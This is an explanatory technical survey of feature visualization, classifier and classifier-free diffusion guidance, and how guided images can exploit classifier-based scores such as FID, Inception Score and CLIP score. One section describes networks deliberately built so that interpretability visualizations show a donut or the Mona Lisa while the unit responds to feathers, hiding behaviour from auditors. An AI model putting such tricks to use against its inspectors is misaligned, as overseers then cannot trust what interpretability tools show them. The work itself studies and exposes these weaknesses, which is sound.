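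Fel and colleagues wanted natural-looking pictures without a trained generator. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. People recognize objects mainly by phase. The method, called MACO, therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images such as those in ImageNet and optimizes only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. Static is then impossible to build up, because the high frequencies never get more energy than they have in photographs. The only other aids are random crops and added noise.

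To see what these aids do, Fel and colleagues removed them one at a time on a classifier called FlexiViT. They measured naturalness by FID, a standard distance between two sets of images, where lower is closer to photographs:

| Method | Activation of the class unit | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 324.5 |
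| Fourier with random transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier without them | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Within each method, images with higher activation were less natural. But when each method used its own aids, MACO beat the Fourier method on both activation and naturalness, so a better prior can make images more natural without lowering activation.

Other networks also recognized the MACO pictures more often. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to between 64% and 96% of the MACO pictures made for FlexiViT, compared with 25% to 61% of the Fourier pictures. In a study with 174 people, participants looked at visualizations of a unit, then at two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. The MACO pictures helped them more than the Fourier pictures, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no visualization.

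### Natural-looking images from CLIP

Pixel search can also produce whole scenes from a text prompt. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimized the similarity between an image and a text according to CLIP. They wrote the image as a sum of 224 components at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224,

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)),

where resize enlarges each component Pᵣ to full size and tanh keeps the pixel values in range. Each of 100 steps updated all the components together, using gradients averaged over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and noise, and over three CLIP models. The results included recognizable volcanoes, city skylines and national flags, with no training of any generator.

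The full-size component can represent any image by itself, so adding the coarser components doesn't restrict which images are possible. It changes how fast the search moves in different directions. The single red value in the 1 × 1 component shifts the red of all 50,176 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Fine static cancels out in that sum, while a broad change of color adds up. The coarse components therefore push the image quickly toward large shapes, and static has less influence on the result. Fort and Whitaker found that the finished images had about the same mix of frequencies as photographs.

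In Fort and Whitaker's comparison, plain gradient ascent on pixels against CLIP produced the usual adversarial patterns. Adding shifts, noise and the extra CLIP models produced some structure but no coherent scene. Adding components at several resolutions then produced one. The same kind of scorer and gradient thus gave either static or a landscape, depending on the path the search took. But the evidence is mostly sample pictures, and quality varied between runs and prompts. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker have no full theory of why the method works.

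A natural-looking image can still exploit the scorer. CLIP responds to lettering, so an image optimized to match "volcano" can score higher by containing the written word. The choice of resolutions doesn't prevent this, since lettering consists of large, clean shapes. Fort and Whitaker discouraged it by subtracting a multiple of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" from the score. They used a similar correction to prevent several images from overlapping.

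### How much of the picture comes from the prior

When a prior makes a picture legible, some of what people recognize may come from the prior. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls this kind of regularization a "pre-interpretation" because it expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images before anyone looks at it. For example, Gabriel Goh used a generator network to visualize a Yahoo classifier for pornographic images. The images with the lowest scores showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Goh took this as a sign of which harmless pictures Yahoo had used in training, and Offert takes it as a sign of bias built into the classifier. The generator complicates both readings because it could only produce natural-looking images. The lowest-scoring image therefore had to resemble a natural scene of some kind,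 even if the classifier would have scored some patterns of static lower.

The risk depends on what the prior contains. Total variation contains no information about peppers, so if a search from noise with that penalty produces a recognizable pepper, the information must have come from the classifier. A generator trained on ImageNet has learned what peppers look like, and could produce a complete one even if the classifier responded only to shiny green. Fel and colleagues rejected trained generators because they saw no way to separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's.

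Changing the starting image partly tests how much of the result comes from that image. Nguyen and colleagues started searches for one hidden unit from very different pictures, including a photocopier and a truck. The searches from those two both ended in a yellow dog, which can't have come from the starting images. Searches for the bell pepper unit that began with a stuffed or cut-open pepper ended in whole ones, perhaps because the classifier gives stuffing little weight. In other cases the starting image had more influence. When a search began with the average of a group of ostrich photographs, the result kept its color scheme and general layout, though the details changed.

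In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the internal vector that Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images, computes for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer. They optimized an image with components at many resolutions until its own vector at that layer pointed in a similar direction. They then had GPT-5, which was not used in the optimization, identify what each image showed. For vectors from the first of 34 layers, it recognized more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons.

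GPT-5 received the category as a hint, and a blind guess among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognizable. Still, components at different resolutions contain no information about animals, so that information must have come from Gemma's vectors. A failure is harder to interpret because, as Wybitul and colleagues warn, their prior may be too restrictive and may hide matches that don't look like natural pictures. Fel and colleagues make a similar point about MACO: if a classifier relies on an unnatural feature, an accurate visualization may have to look unnatural.

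### Pictures that mislead about photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how they treat photographs. In one, they took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a visualization search. They then wired these into a new unit whose activation is in effect

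A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large constant and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. On a photograph, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During a visualization search, the second term vanishes and A equals D, so the picture shows a donut although the unit responds to feathers. E was right 99.49% of the time, since images that start from noise are easy to tell from photographs at every step.

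When Geirhos and colleagues did this to the entire last layer of an ImageNet classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the visualization show the Mona Lisa. A second method needs no extra classifier and instead adds units that are inactive on photographs but turn on at the unusually high activations that visualization searches reach. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

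A company could use such tricks to hide a network's behavior from an auditor, but the tricks require control over the network. To see whether ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues fed last-layer visualizations back into an unaltered classifier and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. They set the similarity of two photographs of the same class to 1 and that of photographs from different classes to 0. Compared with photographs of their own class, the visualizations scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. The test covers one method on one older network, but it suggests that a picture can produce the right output through intermediate activations that photographs seldom produce.

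They also proved that no improvement in the search can guarantee reliable visualizations, because a function's highest and lowest points don't determine the rest of it. Suppose a rule predicts a unit's activations from the two images that maximize and minimize its activation, along with their scores. For neural networks in general, there is always a network with the same two images and scores where the rule is wrong by at least half the unit's range on some input. Always guessing the midpoint of the range would have a worst-case error no larger than that.

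Even a linear score has this problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its highest-scoring image sets each value to 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its weight, so the image shows the sign of each weight but not its size. The theorem concerns worst cases, and visualizations may still help with typical photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest ideas but not to confirm them, and always alongside real images that strongly activate the unit. They add that real images aren't a complete safeguard, citing 2024 work by Nanfack and others that manipulated those too.

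### Error or true report

If a pattern of static excites the bell pepper unit every time, it isn't obvious whether the network has made an error or the picture correctly shows what the unit computes. The donut picture helps separate these two questions because it strongly excites the donut unit, and so correctly shows an input that produces high activation. It is misleading only if taken as a description of how the unit responds to photographs.

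Fooling images often contain recognizable features of the class. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. A classifier learns only to tell the classes apart, so it can assign a class to a region of image space far larger than the one its training photographs occupy. Orange on blue may distinguish starfish from the other 999 classes, but the classifier is still wrong to label the fooling image a starfish.

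Patterns that look like static may also carry real information. Fort and Whitaker cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and others, 2019) for the view that adversarial patterns are predictive, even though people can't see what they predict. On this view, a classifier that responds to them is doing what its training rewarded. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes show such patterns less often, so recognizing objects doesn't require this response.

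Hidden units are harder to judge because they have no labels for what they should detect. One visualization in the 2016 study looks like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activate the unit most also include whales and sharks, so it may respond to anything underwater. Nguyen and colleagues applied two other methods and still couldn't tell whether the unit combines these things or their procedure had blended them. Individual units may not be the right thing to study. When Szegedy and colleagues picked random combinations of units, the images that activated each combination had as much in common as the images that activated a single unit.

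A strange pattern that activates a hidden unit is an error only relative to some claim about what the unit detects. For example, photographs of whales can refute the claim that a unit detects turtles if they also activate it. A class probability or an aesthetic score is already meant to measure something specific, so static that scores highly on either counts as exploitation, even if it reveals exactly what the network computes.

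## Classifier guidance and the charge that it fools classifiers

Following a classifier's gradient usually produces static unless something keeps the image close to real photographs. Classifier guidance uses the same kind of gradient while a diffusion model generates the image, so each push toward a label is paired with a denoising step that pulls the image back toward plausible pictures. In 2021 the method set records for image quality on ImageNet. The metrics used to measure that quality also rely on a classifier, which raised the question of whether guidance had improved the images or only raised their scores by fooling that classifier.

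### How a classifier steers denoising

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wanted a diffusion model to generate images of a chosen ImageNet class y. Their main sampler draws fresh random noise at every step as well as at the start. The model predicts a mean μ and a covariance Σ from the current image xₜ₊₁, and the sampler draws the slightly cleaner image xₜ from the normal distribution N(μ, Σ).

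To generate class y, each step should instead draw from

p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, y) = Z · p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) · p(y | xₜ),

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) is the ordinary denoising step, and p(y | xₜ) is the classifier's probability for the label. Drawing from this product exactly is impractical, but a good approximation takes three steps:

1. Near μ, replace the curve log p(y | xₜ) with a straight line, its first-order Taylor expansion: log p(y | μ) + (xₜ − μ)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of log p(y | xₜ) at μ.
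2. Add this line to the logarithm of the denoising step, which is −½(xₜ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(xₜ − μ) plus a constant.
3. Complete the square. The sum becomes −½(xₜ − μ − Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(xₜ − μ − Σg) plus a constant.

The result is another normal distribution with the same covariance and its mean shifted to μ + Σg. The linear approximation is accurate if the classifier's log probability has little curvature over the region one step can reach, and that region shrinks as the number of steps grows.

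Dhariwal and Nichol also multiply the shift by a scale s, which makes the new mean

μ + sΣ∇ log p(y | xₜ).

Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the current step and the classifier's slope there is 2. The shift is then 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, or a fifth of a standard deviation. At s = 10 the shift is two standard deviations, which the unguided step would rarely reach. For samplers that add no fresh noise, the equivalent is to subtract s σₜ∇ log p(y | xₜ) from the predicted noise.

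Raising the scale s has the same effect as sharpening the classifier's probabilities, because s∇ log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)ˢ. If the classifier gives one image a 90% probability of belonging to the class and another 50%, guidance favors the first by a factor of 1.8 at s = 1 and by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, at s = 10. Generation therefore concentrates on the images to which the classifier assigns the highest probability. When those probabilities match what people see, the images become clearer examples of the class and less varied, but a high scale also amplifies any errors the classifier makes.

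### Two metrics built on a classifier

Researchers usually judged such images by Inception Score and FID, both computed with the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 or a close relative. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) gives the first as

Inception Score = exp( E[ KL( C(x) ‖ C̄ ) ] ),

where C(x) is the list of class probabilities for a generated image x, C̄ is the average of those lists over all generated images, E is the average over images and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the classifier is certain about every image and the images cover all 1,000 classes evenly, the score is 1,000. If every image gets the same probabilities, it is 1. The formula contains no real photographs, and Dhariwal and Nichol point out that a generator could score well by memorizing a small part of its training data.

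FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, does use photographs. It takes the classifier's internal features just before the class outputs, and compares their mean m and covariance S between real and generated images:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½).

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better, and a set of images that all look alike scores badly because the covariance of its features is too small. *Precision* and *recall* measure quality and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones.

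### What guidance did on ImageNet

Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance on two generators of 256 by 256 images, one trained without class labels and one that had received the label of every training image:

| Generator | Scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | No guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
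| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | No guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

At scale 1, the classifier gave images from the generator without labels a probability of about 50% for the wanted class, but Dhariwal and Nichol did not see that class in them. Scale 10 raised the probability to nearly 100%, and images meant to show a Pembroke Welsh corgi now mostly did. This is the reverse of over-optimization, because the classifier's moderate scores were too high and pushing them higher brought the images closer to the true aim. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could increase the scale by a factor of ten without getting adversarial examples.

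In theory, a guidance scale of 1 should have been enough. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier guiding a perfect generator at that scale gives the distribution of real images with the chosen label, which an unguided generator trained with labels should also produce. But the guided generator had an FID of 33.03, compared with 10.94 for the one trained with labels, so the classifier's gradient fell far short of that ideal.

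For the generator trained with labels, a guidance scale of 1 gave the best FID. As the scale increased from 1 to 10, the Inception Score and precision rose, while FID got worse and recall fell to 0.32. FID also gets worse when images are less varied, so the worse FID doesn't show that individual pictures deteriorated.

The improvement at scale 10 is open to some doubt. For the generator without labels, ordinary FID fell by more than half, but a variant called sFID worsened from 6.35 to 10.40. sFID uses features that preserve position in the image, so it is more sensitive to overall layout.

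The usual competitors at the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The guided generator had a better FID than BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN (4.59 against 6.95), and higher recall (0.52 against 0.28).

### Why the classifier has to learn from noisy images

A guiding classifier has to score partly denoised images, and the early ones are almost pure noise. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained theirs on images with the same range of noise as their diffusion model's training images, and added random crops to reduce overfitting.

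An ordinary classifier stops working after surprisingly little noise is added to an image. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognize female faces in clean photographs of celebrities, and another to do so in noisy versions. The first network's accuracy fell to random guessing within the first 100 of the 400 steps that add noise. Generation runs through those steps in reverse, so a classifier trained only on clean images does no better than chance for most of the process.

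When a classifier trained only on clean pictures is given noisy ones, its gradient is close to random. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on simple pictures of four kinds of sports balls, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time. A clean-trained classifier identified 99.2% of the clean pictures but only 26.65% of the noisy ones, while a noise-trained classifier identified 64.1% of the noisy ones. During generation, the clean-trained classifier's gradients at successive steps were nearly perpendicular to each other, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be. It recognized the requested ball in only 15.6% of the finished pictures, compared with 96.9% when the noise-trained classifier both guided the generator and judged the results. The clean-trained classifier's failure isn't a case of exploitation, because its score never rose.

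One remedy is to denoise first, so that the classifier scores the rough estimate x̂₀ instead of xₜ. Backpropagation must then also run through the generator, which takes more time and memory. In the sports-ball test, this raised accuracy to 39.1%. Smoothing the gradient with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, changed nothing by itself, but combining it with denoising raised accuracy to 85.9% and cut FID from 126.5 to 24.3. The noise-trained classifier's FID was slightly worse, at 26.6. However, each figure comes from only 64 images, and the classifier that guided the images also measured their accuracy.

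The 2025 study used 50,176 generated faces per setting and a simpler stabilizer, a moving average v ← 0.99v + 0.01g, which replaces each gradient g with a blend of recent ones. Combining this average with the denoised estimate gave an FID of 13.9 against photographs of the target class, better than the noise-trained classifier's. In all the working setups, this FID improved as guidance got stronger, then worsened once guidance overpowered the diffusion model. In a test on larger images from a ready-made generator, the classifier labeled more than 99% of the faces female. Inspection showed that guidance had made only slight changes to faces that would otherwise have been male, moving them toward features the classifier treats as female.

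Denoising first does not prevent real exploitation either. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) guided an ImageNet generator toward the class "indigo bird" with an unmodified ResNet-50 that scored the denoised estimates. The classifier's loss, which is low when it is confident of the label, reached a low level even in a run whose final image was a failure. In that run, the gradient steered the image toward the classifier's errors.

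Shen and colleagues explain the advantage of noise training by smoothness. Suppose a loss never exceeds C but can jump sharply between neighboring images. Averaging it over random noise of standard deviation σ produces a new loss whose slope is at most

C√(2/π)/σ.

A noise-trained classifier learns something like this average, because it is trained on many noisy versions of the same picture. At σ = 1 the slope is at most about 0.8C, so even a well-chosen tiny change can't move the loss much. At σ = 0.01 the limit is 80C. By this argument, noise training protects a classifier well early in generation and much less in the last steps, when fine detail appears.

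Shen and colleagues also ran each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps on a random background, with no diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced shapes resembling the target birds, a cock and a goldfinch. An adversarially trained classifier also produced recognizable birds, but the ordinary ResNet-50 did not. When they averaged the ResNet-50's gradient over ten random transformations such as shifts, resizing and color changes, the bird's color and shape emerged. Feature visualization uses much the same technique. They conclude that this averaging reduces the problem, but that only extra training could eliminate it.

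### How a gradient pushes images off the data

Photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version of this, in which all the data lie in a flat subspace. Each image is x = Au, where u has d coordinates, A is a matrix with D rows and d perpendicular columns of length 1, and d is much smaller than D. An ideal diffusion model trained on such data pulls every noisy image back toward the subspace, and the pull gets stronger as the noise fades.

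Naive guidance adds a multiple b(t) of the reward's gradient, evaluated directly at the noisy image. If the reward is f(x) = g·x, with g perpendicular to the subspace, every real image has a reward of exactly zero, so the reward contains no information about which images are better. Its gradient is still g everywhere. Guo and colleagues solve for the average position of the samples and find that it is displaced from the subspace by Cg, where C is greater than e^(−5/2)b₀, or about 0.08b₀, and b₀ is a lower limit on the strength of the guidance. In the earlier linear example, g would be entirely part of the scorer's error, and no test on real images would detect it.

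The result depends on the proof's assumption that the noise variance follows 1 − exp(−√t). If the variance follows 1 − exp(−t) instead, the pull in the same equation becomes strong enough near the end to bring the average all the way back to the subspace, provided the steps are infinitely small. Actual generators, however, take finite steps and have imperfect denoisers. In a simulation with a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, Guo and colleagues found that naive guidance left samples considerably further from the subspace than their own method did.

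Their method computes the reward on the denoised estimate and backpropagates to xₜ, as in the remedy for clean-trained classifiers. They prove that this gradient lies in the subspace for any g and any distribution of the data within the subspace. An ideal denoiser's estimate does not depend on the part of xₜ perpendicular to the subspace, because that part is pure noise. The reward therefore doesn't change when xₜ moves in a perpendicular direction, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A perfect noise-trained classifier would have the same property, because pure noise carries no information about the label.

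An image that stays in the subspace can still drift within it. Guo and colleagues also guided Stable Diffusion with a network whose last layer had random weights, so its score was unrelated to quality. As the reward rose over repeated rounds, detailed photographic scenes turned into abstract, stylized ones. The theorem rules out meaningless gains in score from leaving the subspace, at least for an ideal denoiser and flat data, but the score can still rise meaninglessly within it.

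### The charge of an adversarial attack

Ho and Salimans (2022) observed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier guidance moves an image along a classifier's gradient, as a gradient-based adversarial attack does. They asked whether guidance might do well on FID and Inception Score simply because it is adversarial against classifiers like the one used to compute those metrics. They also noted that it resembles GANs, whose generators learn from another network's gradient and were already known to score well on both metrics.

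The charge holds only if patterns that raise the guiding classifier's score also affect Inception-v3, a different network. This is plausible because both networks learned from ImageNet labels, and classifiers trained for the same task often share errors.

Both the Inception Score and FID can be manipulated. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) describes small alterations to a GAN's images that raised their Inception Score to 900.15, when the best published scores were around 10. The altered images looked no more natural than the originals. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) shows images of random noise that score above 135, higher than Dhariwal and Nichol's generator scored with class labels but no guidance. The same paper reports that imperceptible changes to ImageNet photographs raised their FID to about 7,900, so good images can also receive a very poor FID.

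FID can also fall without any picture improving. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers resampled a generator's faces so that the classifier's top ImageNet labels occurred together as often as they did for real faces. FID fell sharply, although those labels have little to do with faces. A version of FID that uses CLIP's features hardly changed.

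A simple check is therefore to recompute FID with a network trained for a different purpose. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) did this for an image compression method, using SwAV, a network trained without class labels. The method's advantage persisted, so its gains did not come merely from matching ImageNet classes. These studies show that classifier-based metrics can give misleading results, but not that classifier guidance caused them to do so.

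### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans answered their own question by removing the classifier. They trained one diffusion model to predict noise both with a label c and without it, by deleting the label from a random share of the training examples. Deleting it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% was worse. At each generation step the model makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

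ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(xₜ, c) − w ε(xₜ).

This equals ε(xₜ, c) + w[ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)]. The bracketed term is the difference the label makes, and *classifier-free guidance* exaggerates it by a factor set by w. With w = 0 there is no guidance.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which implies that any generator contains an implicit classifier, with p(c | x) proportional to p(x | c)/p(x). If both noise predictions were exact, the bracket would equal −σₜ times the gradient of log p(c | x), and the method would be classifier guidance using that implicit classifier. Real predictions are inexact, so their difference need not be the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans conclude that these steps cannot be interpreted as a gradient-based attack on an image classifier.

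The metrics improved anyway. For 128 by 128 ImageNet images and 256 denoising steps, they measured:

| Guidance strength w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

The FID of 2.43 beat the 2.97 of classifier guidance at the same image size, but reaching it took more computation because each step needs two predictions. With half as many steps, which makes the computation about equal, the best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than classifier guidance.

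This is good evidence that guidance can produce low FIDs and high Inception Scores without a classifier's gradient. Some of the earlier gains may still have come from fooling Inception-v3, since two methods can reach similar scores for different reasons. The technical argument is also limited, because a direction that only roughly matches the gradient of an implicit classifier can still move an image toward that classifier's errors.

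The last rows of the table show that a generator can overshoot without an outside scorer. At w = 4 the Inception Score was five times its unguided value, but FID was three times as bad, and strongly guided samples had oversaturated colors. Ho and Salimans illustrate part of the cause with a toy distribution of three overlapping clusters, one per class. As guidance gets stronger, each class moves away from the other two and shrinks into a small region where its label is most certain. Images in such a region are easy to classify, which raises the Inception Score, but they no longer represent the variety of the class.

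### The human test in GLIDE

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) used human judgments to assess how much guidance helps, because metrics alone couldn't show this. GLIDE is a text-to-image diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, and a second model enlarges its images from 64 by 64 pixels to 256 by 256. To use classifier-free guidance, the researchers trained the main model further with 20% of the captions left blank.

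The alternative was *CLIP guidance*, which puts CLIP in the classifier's place. The shifted mean is

μ + sΣ∇(f(xₜ)·g(c)),

where f(xₜ) is CLIP's vector for the noisy image and g(c) its vector for the caption. Nichol and colleagues trained a special CLIP on noisy images for the purpose. Earlier users had guided generators with the public CLIP models, but usually needed random transformations and additional penalties to get recognizable pictures. In a side-by-side comparison, the noise-trained version gave pictures of equal or higher quality without these aids.

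Nichol and colleagues generated images for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, while varying the strength of CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance. Classifier-free guidance gave a better or nearly as good trade-off between FID and Inception Score, and between precision and recall. But for a given FID, CLIP guidance gave a much higher *CLIP score*, which measures how well an image matches its caption according to CLIP. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score.

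To test this, they showed people two images at a time and asked which looked more photorealistic or which better matched the caption. People could also call a tie, which counted as half a win for each. Preliminary comparisons found the strength that people liked best for each method, and the final ones, with 1,000 comparisons for each question, used those settings. Nichol and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a lead of Δ points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)):

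| Elo rating for | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | −88.6 | −73.2 | 82.7 |
| Caption match | −106.2 | 29.3 | 110.9 |

Classifier-free guidance beat CLIP guidance on both questions, by margins that correspond to winning about 71% of comparisons for photorealism and 62% for caption match. Human judgments therefore differed from CLIP score even on caption match, which CLIP score is supposed to measure.

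CLIP guidance still beat no guidance on caption match, with a lead that corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. For photorealism the figure is 52%, which could easily be chance. The caption result shows that CLIP's gradient carried information people could see, since adversarial patterns alone would have given them no reason to prefer its images.

The test supports the suspicion about adversarial examples but doesn't prove it. Human raters compared the methods with each at its own best guidance strength, not at the settings where CLIP guidance had raised CLIP score the most, and no one isolated a pattern in the images that CLIP responded to and people didn't. Nichol and colleagues also point out that classifier-free guidance uses what the generator has learned, while CLIP guidance depends on a separate and sometimes smaller network. Guidance from a weaker network could produce less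 convincing pictures even if the images didn't fool it.

Another comparison in GLIDE suggests that CLIP guidance failed to improve realism partly because CLIP doesn't measure realism well, whether an optimizer follows its gradient or only selects images by its score. People compared GLIDE's images with those of DALL-E, an earlier text-to-image model from OpenAI, with and without using CLIP to pick the best of n DALL-E images, which requires no gradient. At one setting of DALL-E's randomness, the selection cut GLIDE's win rate for caption match from 80% to 69%, while its win rate for photorealism rose from 84% to 87%. At a higher setting, the win rate for caption match fell from 83% to 71% and the one for photorealism from 91% to 89%. So selection by CLIP also made images match their captions better but did almost nothing for realism.

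### Judging with a relative of the scorer

GLIDE guided its images with one CLIP model and scored them with another. The first was a larger network trained on noisy 64 by 64 images, and the second was a public CLIP model. But both had the same training objective, and half of the first model's main training data came from the dataset behind the public models. These similarities were apparently enough for CLIP guidance to get better CLIP scores than the method that people preferred.

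Evaluating images with a different model from the one that guided them is therefore a weak safeguard if both models belong to the same family. When Shen and colleagues tested their random transformations on text prompts, they guided an ImageNet generator with one CLIP model and computed the CLIP score with a larger one to avoid rewarding adversarial images. Their method scored 27.7, and four earlier methods scored between 24.3 and 25.9. Using the larger model would expose errors peculiar to the smaller one, but any error that the two share would raise both scores. A network trained on a different task, such as SwAV, shares fewer of those errors, and human judges are the most direct check when the goal concerns what people see.

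## Steering by reward at generation time, and why it overshoots

Guided images can turn out badly because of the scorer or because of the steering. Even if a scorer measured exactly what people want, a method that pushed too hard along the scorer's gradient could produce images that are all alike or that omit part of the prompt. Telling these two faults apart requires a definition of correct steering to compare a method's output with.

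### The distribution that steering aims for

Let p(x) be the generator's own distribution over images for some prompt, and let the reward r(x) be whatever score the steering tries to raise. The *reward-tilted distribution* is

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z,

where λ sets the strength of the tilt and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one image has a reward 2 points higher than another, a tilt with λ = 1 multiplies its odds against the other by e², or about 7.4. An image that the generator never produces stays impossible. Classifier guidance aims at the special case in which the reward is the log probability of a label.

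The tilt is the usual formal target because it buys reward at the lowest cost in distance from the generator. For any distribution q,

E_q[r] − KL(q ‖ p)/λ = (log Z)/λ − KL(q ‖ p_λ)/λ,

where E_q[r] is the average reward under q. The left side is the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the generator. The right side is largest when q equals p_λ, since a divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide. No other distribution at the same divergence from the generator can then have a higher average reward, because its left side would be larger too.

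Correct steering does not protect against errors in the scorer. If a scorer overrates an image by 3 points, an exact tilt with λ = 1 makes the image about 20 times too likely relative to the others. Unlike best-of-n, a tilt has no fixed limit on how much it can raise an image's probability, so a large λ can make very rare images common.

### What a half-denoised image could become

A half-denoised image xₜ could still turn into many different finished images x₀. To produce the tilt exactly, a sampler has to take all of them into account through the function

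h(xₜ) = E[ exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ ],

which averages the exponential of the reward over everything xₜ could become. At each step the sampler moves the image along the gradient of log h, and with a suitable noise schedule the finished images follow the reward-tilted distribution.

For one kind of scorer, training supplies this average. A classifier trained on noisy images learns the probability of a label given xₜ, which is the average of its probability over the possible finished images. That is h for λ = 1, with the log probability as the reward. For most rewards no such network exists, and computing h is out of reach. Exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, according to results cited by Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*

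In practice, developers draw k guesses at the finished image and average exp(λr) over them. Each guess requires extra denoising and a backward pass, so k is small and often 1. With a single guess, the estimate of log h is λ times that guess's reward. Over many steps, the sampler then follows the average of the logarithm, whereas the exact method uses the logarithm of the average. Smaller steps average out the randomness of the guesses but don't remove this bias.

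### Overshooting with a perfect reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this shortcut is enough to cause overshooting, even when the reward contains no errors. They solve the case of a Gaussian generator and a quadratic reward exactly, and the effect appears even in one dimension. Suppose the generator produces numbers from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is −(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1.

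Suppose that from some half-denoised state the possible endpoints have mean m and variance v. Averaging exp(−λ(x − 1)²) over them gives

log h = −λ(m − 1)² / (1 + 2λv) + constant,

while the average of −λ(x − 1)² is −λ(m − 1)² − λv. The slopes with respect to m differ by a factor of 1 + 2λv, so a single guess pulls too hard by that factor. With λ = 1, the pull is three times too strong at the start, when v = 1, and correct at the end, when v = 0. The exact pull is weaker because the exponential gives most weight to endpoints that are already close to 1, and those have little to gain from a push.

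The formulas give these results, with the exact tilt of strength 4.9 added for comparison:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Average reward | Divergence from generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0 | 1 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Exact tilt, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| One guess, λ = 1 | 1.08 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 1.15 |
| Exact tilt, λ = 4.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 1.15 |

The reward is highest at 1, but the one-guess method pushes the mean past that point. An exact tilt never does this, however large λ is. The overshoot happens because a very noisy state gives little information about where it will end, so early guesses lean toward the generator's mean of 0. Halfway through denoising, a state whose guesses average 1 would end at 1.41 if the guidance stopped there. Later steps only partly correct this.

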